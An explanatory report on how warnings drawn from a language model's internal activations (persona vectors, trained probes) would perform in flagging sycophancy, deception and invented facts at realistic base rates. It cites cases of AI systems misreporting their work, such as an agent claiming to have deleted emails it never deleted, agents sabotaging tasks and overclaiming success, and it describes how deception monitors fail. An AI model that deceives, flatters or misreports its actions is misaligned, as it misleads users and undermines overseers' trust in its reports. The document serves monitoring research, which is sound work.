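# Warning users when a model's internals show sycophancy, deception or invention: how such alerts would perform at realistic base rates

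## From a reading of the model's internals to a warning on the screen

A trait alert is a warning that a chat interface would show when measurements inside a language model suggest that its answer is sycophantic, deceptive or made up. A sycophantic answer tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. A made-up answer, which researchers call a hallucination, presents invented information as fact. All three are hard to catch from the text because a flattering or invented answer usually reads as well as an honest one. The proposal rests on the finding that some of these traits correspond to patterns in the numbers a model computes before and while it writes, and that software can read those patterns as they occur. Whether such a warning would help users depends on how often it is right, how many false alarms they would see, and whether it would change how they rely on the model's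 answers.

### Activations and persona vectors

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and every layer turns it into a long list of numbers, called activations. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a display for chatbot users built on the open model LLaMa2Chat-13B. In that model, the list has 5,120 entries for every token at every layer. A single entry seldom means anything by itself, because the model spreads each concept over many entries. But researchers can treat the whole list as a point in a space of 5,120 dimensions, and they have repeatedly found that a concept corresponds to a direction in that space.

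A persona vector is a direction of this kind for a character trait. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) introduced the name and described an automated way to find one from only a trait's name and description. The software writes prompts that bring out opposite behaviours, records the activations under each, and subtracts one set from the other. To check the vectors, the researchers added them to a model's activations during a conversation. Adding the sycophancy vector made the model start to flatter, and adding the hallucination vector made it start to invent things. So the direction has some causal effect on the behaviour.

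In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) used five pairs of system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts) for each trait. One prompt in each pair called for the trait and the other for its opposite. They asked the model the same 40 questions under all ten prompts, which gave 400 responses, and used a second language model to remove responses that didn't show what the prompt had called for. They then averaged the activations over each remaining response, averaged the results separately for the trait prompts and the opposite prompts, and subtracted one of these two averages from the other.

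To score a new activation **a** against a persona vector **v**, they project one onto the other:

s = (**a** · **v**) / ‖**v**‖²

The dot in the numerator means multiplying matching entries and adding the products, and ‖**v**‖² is the squared length of the vector. In a two-dimensional example, if the sycophantic responses average (5, 2) and the honest ones average (1, −1), subtraction gives **v** = (4, 3), with a squared length of 16 + 9 = 25. A new activation of (3, 1) has a dot product of 12 + 3 = 15 with **v**, so its score is 15/25 = 0.6. An activation of (−3, 4) is longer but scores zero, because it is at right angles to the sycophancy direction and the score depends only on the part of an activation that lies along that direction.

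The flattery group's average scores 1.04 and the honesty group's scores 0.04. These averages are always exactly one unit apart, so a score of 0.6 puts the new activation a little over halfway from typical honesty to typical flattery. But the zero point is arbitrary and depends on the model, and a raw 0.5 for sycophancy need not match a raw 0.5 for toxicity. Karny and colleagues therefore rescaled each trait by the highest and lowest scores they could provoke in simulated conversations.

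They also took their reading at the last token of the user's message, just before the model begins its reply. A warning can therefore appear before the first word of the answer, but it rests on a forecast, because the answer does not exist yet.

### Trained probes

The other common kind of trait monitor is a probe, a small classifier that learns from labelled examples. The simplest version, described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), multiplies each activation by a list of weights, averages the results over the tokens, adds a constant and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. This arithmetic is close to a projection, but a persona vector comes directly from a subtraction, while training repeatedly adjusts a probe's weights to reduce its errors on the labelled examples. A probe can therefore learn to discount features that vary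 a lot but are unrelated to the trait. It can also learn quirks of its training set, and it usually needs more data. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained theirs on more than a million labelled pieces of conversation.

It would usually be a mistake for an interface to display a probe's output as a probability, even though it looks like one. Alfano and colleagues gave harmful and harmless examples equal weight in training, which is sensible for teaching a probe to tell them apart. But harmful examples are a small minority of ordinary traffic, so a score of 0.9 from such a probe does not mean a 90% chance that the example is harmful.

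Karny and colleagues argue for reading a model's internals, rather than having a second model read its answer, because a model may settle on agreeing with the user while its wording gives no sign of it. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) states a theorem that limits this argument: activations are a fixed function of the text that went into the model, so an ideal reader with the same text could do at least as well without them. Real readers are not ideal, and a probe needs little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations. These are good practical reasons to use activation monitors, but they do not justify telling users that the warning comes from the model's hidden intentions.

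### From a score to an alert

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to put their savings into a friend's restaurant. The sycophancy score is 0.6, above the operator's threshold of 0.5, so a banner appears over the reply: "This answer may be telling you what you want to hear." The user can look for a second opinion, question the chatbot further, or carry on reading. The banner doesn't help them choose, because a single score doesn't show which sentence is at fault.

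Whether the banner was right depends on the answer itself, and there are four possible outcomes.

| | The answer is sycophantic | The answer is not sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| **Score above the threshold** | correct alert | false alert |
| **Score below the threshold** | missed case | correct silence |

Several rates follow from this table, and people often confuse them. The base rate is the share of all answers in which the trait is present. Sensitivity is the share of answers with the trait that trigger an alert. The false-positive rate is the share of answers without it that trigger one. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are correct. Alert burden is the number of alerts, and of false alerts, that one person sees in a given time.

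If ten of 100 answers are sycophantic, and a monitor flags eight of those ten and nine of the other 90, its sensitivity is 80% and its false-positive rate is 10%. Nine of the 17 alerts are false, so the PPV is 47%. Sensitivity and the false-positive rate describe the monitor at a given threshold, while PPV also depends on the base rate and falls as the trait gets rarer. A user who hears "10% false positives" could easily assume, wrongly, that nine warnings in ten are right.

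The table assumes that someone can tell whether an answer is sycophantic, which is not simple because traits come in degrees. When Karny and colleagues asked three people to rate how strongly 60 system prompts called for a trait, on a scale of ten, the ratings differed from the intended level by about one point on average. Someone has to choose where mild agreeableness becomes sycophancy, and moving that line changes the base rate and every other figure in the table.

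The operator also chooses the threshold. Lowering it catches more real cases but produces more false alerts, so operators tend to start by capping the false-positive rate. Alfano and colleagues, for example, set their threshold so that the probe would flag at most 5% of harmless test conversations. Gao calculates that an operator who wants 95% confidence of staying within a 5% false-positive rate needs at least 59 independent harmless cases, even with the threshold at the highest score among them. (The chance that 59 cases in a row all miss the top 5% of scores is 0.95 to the power of 59, just under 5%.) Those cases also have to resemble the traffic the monitor will be used on. This minimum applies only to limiting false positives and doesn't measure whether the monitor would catch any real cases at that threshold.

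### The unit of decision

All these rates need a unit. "A 5% false-positive rate" could mean 5% of tokens, of turns (one message and its reply) or of whole conversations, and a user would experience these very differently.

Gao calculates how the risk of a false alert grows over a conversation. If a harmless conversation has n independent opportunities for a false alert, each with probability p, the probability of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 5%, that is about 23% for five opportunities, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. So a monitor that wrongly flags one harmless turn in twenty could show a false warning in about two of every five harmless ten-turn conversations.

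Treating false warnings as independent across turns is a strong assumption. They probably cluster, because turns in one conversation share a user, a topic and a tone. Without the assumption, the chance of at least one false warning in ten turns can be anywhere from 5% to 50%. With clustering, many users would see no false warnings and a few would see one after another, which may be worse for trust than an even spread.

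Monitors that score every token are especially prone to false alarms, since a long reply offers hundreds of chances to cross the threshold. Alfano and colleagues' monitor raises an alert at the first token that crosses it. In training, they put most weight on the highest-scoring tokens of each passage, because those are the ones that would set off a false alarm in a harmless passage. They also label conversations in chunks, each a single request, action or explanation. Earlier work often gave one label to a whole turn or conversation, which they argue makes it hard to tell whether a probe can separate a harmful request from a harmless reply. The same concern applies to traits such as sycophancy. If a user begs for praise and gets a frank answer, the conversation contains flattery-seeking but no sycophancy, and a monitor tested only on whole conversations might never have had to distinguish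 the two.

### Trait alerts, misuse monitors and static labels

Most activation monitors in service today are misuse monitors, which help the developer detect users who are trying to get dangerous help, such as assistance with a cyberattack. Google has deployed probes of this kind in Gemini, according to Kramár and colleagues. The user never sees the score. If the score is high, the system can block the reply or take some other step. If it is middling, the researchers' preferred design passes the case to a larger language model to check.

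A trait alert reverses most of this. The monitor watches the model, and the warning goes to the user. The user is the only second stage, and has less time than a reviewing model and often less knowledge of the subject, since people ask chatbots about things they don't know. An error rate that is tolerable when warnings go to an automatic reviewer may not be tolerable when they go to a person, so the engineering of misuse monitors carries over to trait alerts much better than their error budgets do.

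Trait alerts also differ from static labels, such as the line under many chat windows reminding users that the assistant can make mistakes. A static label is always shown, so it cannot single out a bad answer. A trait alert can, but once some answers carry warnings, users may reasonably assume that unmarked answers have passed a check, including the bad ones the alert missed.

### Where the proposal came from, and where it stands

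The idea is older than persona vectors. *The System Model and the User Model* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023), a self-described speculative essay, argued that chatbots should have dashboards as cars do. It proposed "a heads-up from the interface" when a chatbot was behaving badly, with safety-related readings highlighted like a low-fuel light. In response to the objection that such readings would be unreliable, it pointed out that nearby cars on a Tesla's screen sometimes jump between lanes, which usefully reminds the driver that the system's picture of the road is imperfect. This works for a display that is always on, but a triggered alert shows only a warning or nothing, so the user can't see the reading fluctuate below the threshold.

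The next year, Chen and colleagues built a working display that showed traits the model attributed to the user, such as age and education, but no traits of the model itself. Warnings came up again in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, which suggested that a dashboard might "display warnings if safety-relevant features activate". *Dashboards for AI* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025), an update of the earlier essay, lists "warning about problematic internal states" among the uses.

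In August 2025, Anthropic added a reading for the traits at issue and suggested that users might want to see it. A strong sycophancy reading would be a warning that they might not be getting "a straight answer". The suggestion takes up two sentences in a post mostly about monitoring and training models, and it doesn't specify the threshold, the wording or how many false warnings a user should have to tolerate.

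As of early December 2026, no chatbot on the market appears to show its users trait alerts, though a small trial or a feature mentioned only in a help page would be easy to miss. The closest public tool is a research demo from Anthropic and the interpretability platform Neuronpedia, described in *Assistant Axis* (Lu, 2026). Visitors chat with the open model Llama 3.3 70B and watch a live reading of how far it has drifted from its usual assistant character. One of the ready-made conversations is about sycophancy. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab built displays of several traits and tested them on recruited participants, first in *Neural Transparency* (Karny, 2025) and then in later work by Karny and colleagues. These displays all show continuous readings rather than warnings triggered by a threshold.

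Computing demands are unlikely to hold such alerts back. Alfano and colleagues measured a 0.6% loss of output speed with 64 simultaneous users when the probe had one extra graphics processor. Companies already run activation monitors on live traffic for their own purposes. Latent Space, a technology podcast, describes one at the Japanese company Rakuten that catches personal data before it reaches outside providers. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has proposed watching for spikes in a model's internal representations of desperation or panic as an early sign of bad behaviour. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents free software for running such monitors, available since November 2026. A developer supplies a trained probe, which the software runs while the model writes. A high score can stop the response or go into the operator's logs, but a developer who wanted to show it to the user would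 have to build that feature.

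## Tests of how well activation monitors detect traits

To predict how a trait alert would perform, an operator needs the monitor's sensitivity and false-positive rate at the same threshold. Few published tests of trait monitors report both. Most report AUROC, a summary score that can be high even for a monitor that would show users many false warnings.

### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC, sometimes written AUC, is the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen case with the trait scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1. Because AUROC covers all thresholds, it doesn't show the sensitivity or false-positive rate at any particular one.

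Two sycophancy monitors with the same AUROC can catch very different shares of sycophantic answers when few false alerts are allowed. In a hypothetical example, Monitor A scores 90% of sycophantic answers above every honest answer and the other 10% below every honest answer. Monitor B gives all sycophantic answers about the same score, with 10% of honest answers above them and 90% below. Both have an AUROC of 0.90. If the operator accepts false alerts on at most 1% of honest answers, Monitor A still catches 90% of the sycophantic answers, but Monitor B catches none, because any threshold low enough to reach them also flags 10% of the honest ones.

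In *AgentDecept*, B. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents errands in simulated email, shopping and payment apps, with complications such as a corrupted file or an order from a supposed superior. Some agents misreported what they had done. Gemini 3.1 Pro hit a usage limit before deleting a single email, then reported that it had deleted them all. The researchers ran transcripts through a second, open model and trained probes on that model's activations rather than those of the agents themselves.

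Their probe for outright false claims had an AUROC of 0.979, on 37 runs with a false claim and 295 without. With the threshold set to flag 1% of neutral turns, it caught seven of the 37. At 2% it caught 21, and at 5% it caught all of them. (Even 37 out of 37 is compatible with a true sensitivity of about 92%.)

Sensitivity here is measured per run and the false-positive rate per turn, and runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If false alerts were independent, a 2% rate per turn would produce at least one in 28% of clean runs. The AUROC of 0.979 rules that out, assuming it compares whole runs, as the counts suggest. Sixteen of the 37 dishonest runs scored below the 2% threshold, so any clean run above it scored higher than all sixteen. With that AUROC, only about 5% of clean runs could have scored above the threshold. False alerts must have clustered in a few runs, or been less frequent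 in the test runs than in the turns used for calibration. This reasoning gives no limit at the 5% threshold, the only one of the three that caught every dishonest run, because there are no missed runs to compare with.

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) defend AUROC on the ground that ranking is what matters in monitoring. That is fair for an operator whose staff review the hundred most suspicious conversations each day. But the threshold matters for a banner in a chat window, because it determines whether the user sees a warning.

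### Sycophancy

The usual check on a persona vector is whether its score rises with the strength of the trait. Karny found a roughly linear relationship between persona scores and the trait level written into system prompts. But a score could pass this test by reflecting only which prompt was used. If answers under an honesty prompt all scored near 0.1, answers under a flattery prompt all scored near 0.9, and the small differences within each group were noise, the correlation between score and flattery would be close to 1 across all the answers but zero within either group. Most conversations with a commercial chatbot run under one standing prompt written by the operator, so alerts depend on the correlation within a prompt, which a test that pools different prompts doesn't measure.

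Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy test avoids this problem because each sycophantic reply and its honest counterpart answer the same message. A self-described professor states a belief and asks what the model thinks, and the sycophantic reply agrees with a false belief. They compared trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B with directions found by subtracting average activations, the persona vector method applied to scripted replies. Subtraction using only the last token of the reply did best. Its AUROC was 0.976 on new examples about cities, companies, translations and similar claims, and 0.879 on arithmetic, which was not in the training data.

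Some of this performance may come from detecting agreement rather than sycophancy. In 29% of the honest training examples, the model agrees with the user because the user is right. A monitor that detected only agreement would rank sycophantic replies above the 71% of honest replies that disagree and tie them with the 29% that agree, for an AUROC of 0.71 + 0.29/2 = 0.855. The score of 0.976 is well above that, but the arithmetic score is not if the arithmetic examples contain a similar share of honest agreement. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they did not check for this shortcut. A trait alert that relied on it would wrongly warn users when they were right and the model said so.

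It is also unclear how much better monitors can detect traits from activations than from wording alone. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a control using only the frequency of each word in a response reached an AUC of 0.84 to 0.97, between 0.01 and 0.08 below the activation probes. In *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026), probes beat a text-based classifier by about 15 percentage points on a Llama reasoning model but lost to it by about nine on another reasoning model, Falcon-H1R. Because the result seems to vary by model, an operator would have to make this comparison for each one.

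*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Its classifier sorted benchmark responses with 98.3% accuracy, compared with 60% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Pro when asked to judge sycophancy. The classifier was trained on examples labelled by the same rules as the test, which probably explains part of the gap, since a judge without that training may draw the line between politeness and sycophancy differently. The result shows that activations can reproduce a given definition of sycophancy very closely, but not that users would share the definition.

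### Deception

Bajwa and Poesio trained deception monitors by having the model process each truncated true statement twice, once after being told it was an honest assistant and once after being told it was a deceptive one. Several monitors separated new examples of this kind perfectly. On another set, where the answers are identical and only the background in the system prompt makes one of them deceptive, the best AUROC was 0.992. The best AUROC was 0.706 on a role-play set, where the background is identical but one answer is honest and the other is a lie.

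The role-play set comes closer to testing what a user would want an alert to do: tell a lie from an honest answer in the same situation. The monitors seem to have been much better at recognising situations that call for deception. Model size may explain part of the shortfall. Bajwa and Poesio note that a probe from Apollo Research, a group that evaluates AI systems, reached 0.964 on the role-play set with a 70-billion-parameter model, nearly nine times the size of theirs.

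Their results also bear on how Anthropic checked its persona vectors, which was by adding a vector to see if it brought out the behaviour. For deception, the direction found by subtracting averages had the strongest effect on how the model judged a transcript, but a trained probe detected deception better across the two outside sets. A direction can therefore influence a model without being the best available way to monitor it.

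Some deception monitors do worse than chance. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites a study of four models in which probes' average AUC outside their training domain fell to 0.376 after the models had further reinforcement learning that didn't target the probes. It cites a similar figure, 0.374, for models prompted to deceive. An AUC below 0.5 means the monitor tends to score honest answers above deceptive ones, so a warning would, if anything, be evidence that the answer was honest. Results varied widely among the four models.

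The paper's experiments suggest that the choice of training examples can cause this. Probes trained only on cases where the model complied with its instructions got the ranking almost entirely backwards when the model deceived. Probes trained on a mixture of compliant and deceptive cases reached an AUROC of 1.000. A probe trained on a model that always tells the truth can learn either "this is true" or "this is what the model will say", because the two differ only when the model lies.

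The best recent evidence for these monitors comes from *Telling FIBS* (2026), which trained probes to detect false statements on as many as 152,980 examples and tested them on agents that sabotage their assigned tasks. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe for each agent flagged more of the steps after sabotage began than a text monitor built on the large model Kimi K3. It also did better than asking the agent to monitor itself or to report what it had done. This is the right kind of comparison because it uses a fixed, low false-positive rate and tests the probes against methods that read the text. But sabotage by an agent is very different from a chatbot subtly misleading a user about their business plan.

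*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) studies models that give untruthful answers on politically censored topics. Asking a model to classify its own answer, a simpler method than probing, proved a strong baseline, and the main advantage of probes was that they ran quickly and needed little compute. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) trained a probe on sycophancy and tested it on factual lying to find out whether the two share internal mechanisms. To the extent that the probe transfers, separate alerts for sycophancy and deception would fire on some of the same answers, and their labels would suggest a distinction that the monitor can't reliably make. The paper presents the probe as a diagnostic tool and estimates that a deployed monitor would need an AUROC of about 0.9 at a low false-positive rate.

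### Invented facts and faulty tool calls

Invented facts are easier to test for because someone can check them against sources. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, had models write long, detailed answers and used Claude with web search to label each name, date or citation as supported or not. They then trained probes to predict those labels from activations. On Llama-3.3-70B, a simple probe had an AUC of 0.87, and a stronger version, which also makes small changes to the model, had an AUC of 0.90. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, had an AUC of 0.71.

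At a false-positive rate of 10%, the two probes caught 65% and 72% of the invented items. Results were almost the same on medical questions from outside the training data, and the stronger probe caught 95% on short trivia answers. On mathematics problems, the stronger probe had a higher AUROC than the simple probe (0.875 against 0.864) but lower sensitivity. At the 10% false-positive rate, it caught 65% of wrong solutions and the simple probe caught 69%.

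The false-positive rate in long answers is per item, so an answer with 20 correct names and dates would carry two false highlights on average. Obeso and colleagues also tested a system that stopped and declined to answer whenever the score got too high. They found that reducing invented answers by a meaningful amount also eliminated about half of the correct ones, and they judge the method not yet reliable enough for production. Users might tolerate higher error rates in highlights than in refusals, though, because a highlight doesn't withhold the answer.

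The clearest figures of the kind an operator needs come from tool calls, the structured requests a model sends to other software, such as a calendar or a database. A program can check most of these calls. Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, gave 18 models 750 tasks each and trained probes to spot wrong calls from the activations at the last token. They left out models that got a fifth or more of the calls wrong. The probes had AUROCs above 0.80 on most of the remaining models.

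At a threshold that catches 90% of errors, the average false-positive rate (the share of correct calls flagged) was about 34% for 70-billion-parameter models and between 50% and 60% for models of about 8 billion. A high AUROC did not guarantee a tolerable false-positive rate. One 8-billion-parameter model had AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.95, depending on the layer, and false-positive rates of 15% to 35%.

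These estimates are rough. With 30% of the tasks held back for testing, Llama-3.3-70B would have made only about 24 errors in the test set, so two or three hard cases determine where the 90% threshold falls. The estimates also cover faulty tool calls, which aren't a trait, although inventing a parameter is similar to inventing a fact. I would be surprised if sycophancy, which is much harder to define, were easier to detect.

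### From short inputs to long ones

Distribution shift occurs when the cases a monitor handles in use differ from those it learned from. The drop from 0.976 to 0.879 on arithmetic is one example. In another, Yeats and colleagues trained probes on one collection of tool calls and tested them on a different one, and AUROCs peaked at only 0.70 to 0.75.

In the most detailed study of the problem, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemini probes designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Because these probes monitor misuse rather than traits, their error rates are a poor guide to those of trait alerts, but the way they fail is still useful to know.

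The researchers trained most of their probes on short prompts because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. They then hid attack requests in prompts padded with code, and measured false alarms on ordinary coding requests with similar padding, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| How the probe combines token scores | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts |
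|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Learned weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Peak of a moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Sum of 20 separate highest scores | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Highest weighted average in any ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The plain average fails on long prompts because the tokens that score 0 dilute the suspicious ones. If 200 suspicious tokens each score 1 and the rest score 0, a prompt of 1,000 tokens averages 0.2, and a prompt of 900,000 averages about 0.0002. Taking the highest score avoids this dilution but causes more false alarms as inputs get longer. The design in the last row, which the researchers selected for further experiments, averages scores over short windows and takes the highest average. It still missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns.

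A sycophancy monitor that averages over a whole reply dilutes the signal in the same way when a long, otherwise sound report contains one flattering paragraph. Obeso and colleagues found a related weakness in probes for invented facts. Probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 AUC lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones, regardless of how many short examples they had. Training on long answers only slightly reduced performance on short ones, so developers of trait monitors would benefit from starting with long conversations.

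Kramár and colleagues also tested a cascade, in which a language model decides the cases where the probe's score falls in the middle range. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost of using Flash for everything, although the uncertainty ranges were wide. A trait alert could use the same arrangement, which would raise its PPV if the language model judged the trait well. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 60% to 64% on the sycophancy benchmark is a reason to test that before relying on it.

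### What counts as truth for a trait

All these figures measure agreement with labels that contain some errors. Obeso and colleagues used Claude to label their data, and a human annotator agreed with it on 84% of 50 sampled items. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, Claude caught 81% of them and wrongly marked 16% of the unchanged items.

Label errors that large can badly distort a test. If one item in five were invented and the labels had exactly those error rates, a flawless monitor would appear to catch only 56% of invented items and to flag 5% of sound ones. The best probe scored higher, catching 72% with a 10% false-positive rate. Perhaps the labels were more accurate on the models' own answers than on doctored passages, or invention was more common than one in five. The probe may also have learned some of the labeller's mistakes, which would raise its score without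 helping users.

Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *SPANUQ*, labelled each statement by sampling repeated answers from the model and recording how often the samples failed to support it. Their probes predicted these labels with AUROCs of 0.908 to 0.944. But a model that repeats the same falsehood every time looks certain by this standard, so the probes could miss the errors that a user is least likely to notice by asking again.

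Human raters don't always agree on exactly which words are invented. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, studied passages in which several people had marked the invented parts, and found that people often noticed the same error but disagreed about where it began and ended. When they compared each person's marks with the majority of the others, the marks scored 0.29 for exact matches and 0.65 for overlap counted by character, on a scale from 0 to 1. In another example, the same prediction scored from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the benchmark counted characters, words, names or sentences.

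Deception is even harder to label, because the label depends on what the model "believes" and intends. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently call deceptive or honest. In one case from MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent with a security breach to hide from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that all was well, but added stage directions about its rigid posture and steady voice. MASK would label this response dishonest, though it reads more like fiction. When the researchers asked Gemini who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

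In another case, they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and found it very hard to talk the model out of the claim. They think the prompt changed the model's belief about its identity, in which case the false statement was sincere. A monitor that raised no alert in either case could be right, but a benchmark would count a miss. Liars' Bench, a collection of tests for lie detectors, is meant to avoid the question of intent by counting as a lie any statement that the model believes to be false. Smith and colleagues reply that this still requires knowing what the model believes in that context.

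They set sycophancy aside because researchers can measure it from behaviour. That makes it easier to label than deception, but the term covers several behaviours. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire for rating chatbots, separates uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. People gave lower trust ratings to chatbots they rated as obsequious and higher trust ratings to those they rated as excited, while uncritical agreement had no clear relationship with trust. Bajwa and Poesio trained their monitors on agreement with false facts, which is probably not what a user would expect the warning "this answer may be flattering you" to mean.

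### What these tests cannot show about live use

Benchmarks tend to contain clear cases. Alfano and colleagues, testing their misuse probe, left a chunk of conversation unlabelled when different readings of the policy gave different answers. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks with false positives capped at 5%, but that score covers only labelled chunks. *Did you lie?* (2026) excluded one model that did not lie consistently enough. Both choices make sense for building a detector, but in live use an alert also has to either flag or pass the doubtful cases.

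Monitors can also perform worse on real conversations than on scripted ones. Bajwa and Poesio tested a third set of monitors, which detect high-stakes conversations, on real exchanges between people and an assistant. High stakes are a feature of the situation rather than a trait of the model, but the methods were the same. Every monitor's AUROC fell by 0.20 to 0.28, and the best reached 0.774.

A benchmark score also applies to only one version of a model. The drop to 0.376 after further training suggests that an operator would have to repeat the tests after each update, and chatbot companies update their models often. A set of unrelated examples also cannot show how false alerts would be distributed among users. For example, if a monitor responds to a polite tone, polite users would see most of the false warnings, even if the average rate looked acceptable.

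To count the warnings each user would have seen, an operator could run the monitor on live conversations without showing any alerts. Reviewers could then check a sample of those warnings to see how many were right. Measuring sensitivity would take much more work, because the missed cases are among the answers the monitor did not flag. If one unflagged answer in 200 were sycophantic, reviewers would have to read about 10,000 to find 50 misses.

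## How often the traits occur in real conversations

The share of alerts that are correct depends heavily on how common the trait is, and only the companies that run chatbots can count cases across their ordinary traffic. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures. The main source on sycophancy is Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). The sources on deception and invented facts are *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, and the system cards, or safety reports, that OpenAI issues with new models. The table draws on three of these cards: *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Automated graders produced every rate.

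| Source | Traffic | What counted as a case | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude, 37,657 conversations seeking personal guidance, March and April 2026 | Sycophancy | 9% of conversations |
| OpenAI | o3, representative ChatGPT conversations, 2025 | Misrepresenting the model's reasoning or actions | 4.8% of replies |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 Thinking, same conversations | Same | 2.1% of replies |
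| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Thinking, pre-release trials on live traffic, 2025 | Same | 1.6% "of the time" |
| Williams and colleagues | GPT-5.4 Thinking, about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations, March 2026 | Presenting as true what the model's own reasoning marks as untrue | 0.32% of turns |
| Williams and colleagues | Same | Misstating or inventing what a tool returned | 0.21% of turns |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 Thinking, typical ChatGPT prompts, with web browsing | At least one major factual error | 4.8% of replies |
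| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, 54,218 replayed coding tasks from OpenAI staff | Minor misbehaviour, such as overclaiming success | 13.6% of tasks |
| OpenAI | Same | Actions a reasonable user would strongly object to | 0.063% of tasks |

### Sycophancy and the topic of conversation

Anthropic's researchers started with a million conversations on claude.ai and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. In about 6% of these, people sought personal guidance, meaning they asked what they themselves should do about something such as a job, a debt or a partner. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded the assistant on whether it was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, kept its praise in proportion and spoke frankly. The researchers checked a small number of similar verdicts by hand.

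Nine per cent of 6% is about 0.5%, or one conversation in 190. If the grader was accurate, this is a minimum for the whole site, because the researchers did not grade the other 94% of conversations. In many of those, people presumably asked for opinions on their essays, code and business plans.

Sycophancy appeared in 25% of guidance conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of all guidance conversations, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones. The average rate across all topics other than relationships was about 7%.

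Anthropic points to pressure from users as one cause of the higher rate of sycophancy in conversations about relationships. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of those where the user didn't, and users pushed back in 21% of conversations about relationships and 15% of others. But at those rates, the extra pushback would add only about half a percentage point of sycophancy, and the gap between relationships and other topics is about 18 points. Perhaps pushback increases sycophancy much more in conversations about relationships, or Claude tends to agree from the start because it hears only one side of a quarrel.

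OpenAI has published less on sycophancy. In early tests on live traffic, GPT-5's main model gave sycophantic replies 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users. OpenAI did not give the starting level, so these figures don't yield a base rate. A 75% fall would leave a rate of 5% if the starting rate was 20%, but 0.5% if it was 2%. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but not sycophancy. The closest were reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs, at 5.2 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4, and encouraging harmful dependence on the chatbot, at 32.1.

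### Deception and factual error

OpenAI looks for deception by monitoring the chain of thought, the working that a reasoning model writes out before it answers. Williams and colleagues divided misbehaviour into narrower categories and used GPT-5 Thinking to grade each one. The two approaches give different rates for the same model. GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive 1.6% of the time, according to its system card. In the weeks after release, eight narrower categories covering much the same behaviour, from fabricated facts to needless requests for confirmation, added up to 954 cases per 100,000 turns, which is under 1% of turns even if no turn fell into two categories. The graders, category boundaries and traffic all differed, and it isn't possible to tell which contributed most to the gap.

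The definitions differ even more for invented facts. Williams and colleagues counted a fabricated fact only when the chain of thought indicated that the statement was untrue, which excludes inventions the model treated as true. Tests of factual accuracy count any false claim, including one copied from an unreliable website. Neither count measures invention in the ordinary sense of stating something with no basis, which lies somewhere between the two definitions.

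The base rate here also depends on whether errors are counted per claim or per reply. On typical ChatGPT prompts, 4.5% of GPT-5 Thinking's factual claims contained a major or minor error. At about 7.5 claims per reply, that is roughly one wrong claim for every three replies. An alert for any error could therefore have a base rate of up to a third of replies, compared with 4.8% for an alert limited to major errors.

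### Model versions, severity and difficult prompts

Major factual errors appeared in 22.0% of replies from o3 and 20.6% from GPT-4o, compared with 4.8% from GPT-5 Thinking and 11.6% from GPT-5's faster main model. An operator who kept using o3's base rate after switching to GPT-5 Thinking would have overestimated the error rate more than fourfold. Four months later, OpenAI reported error rates below 1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking in five fields, including law, tax and news, when the model could browse the web.

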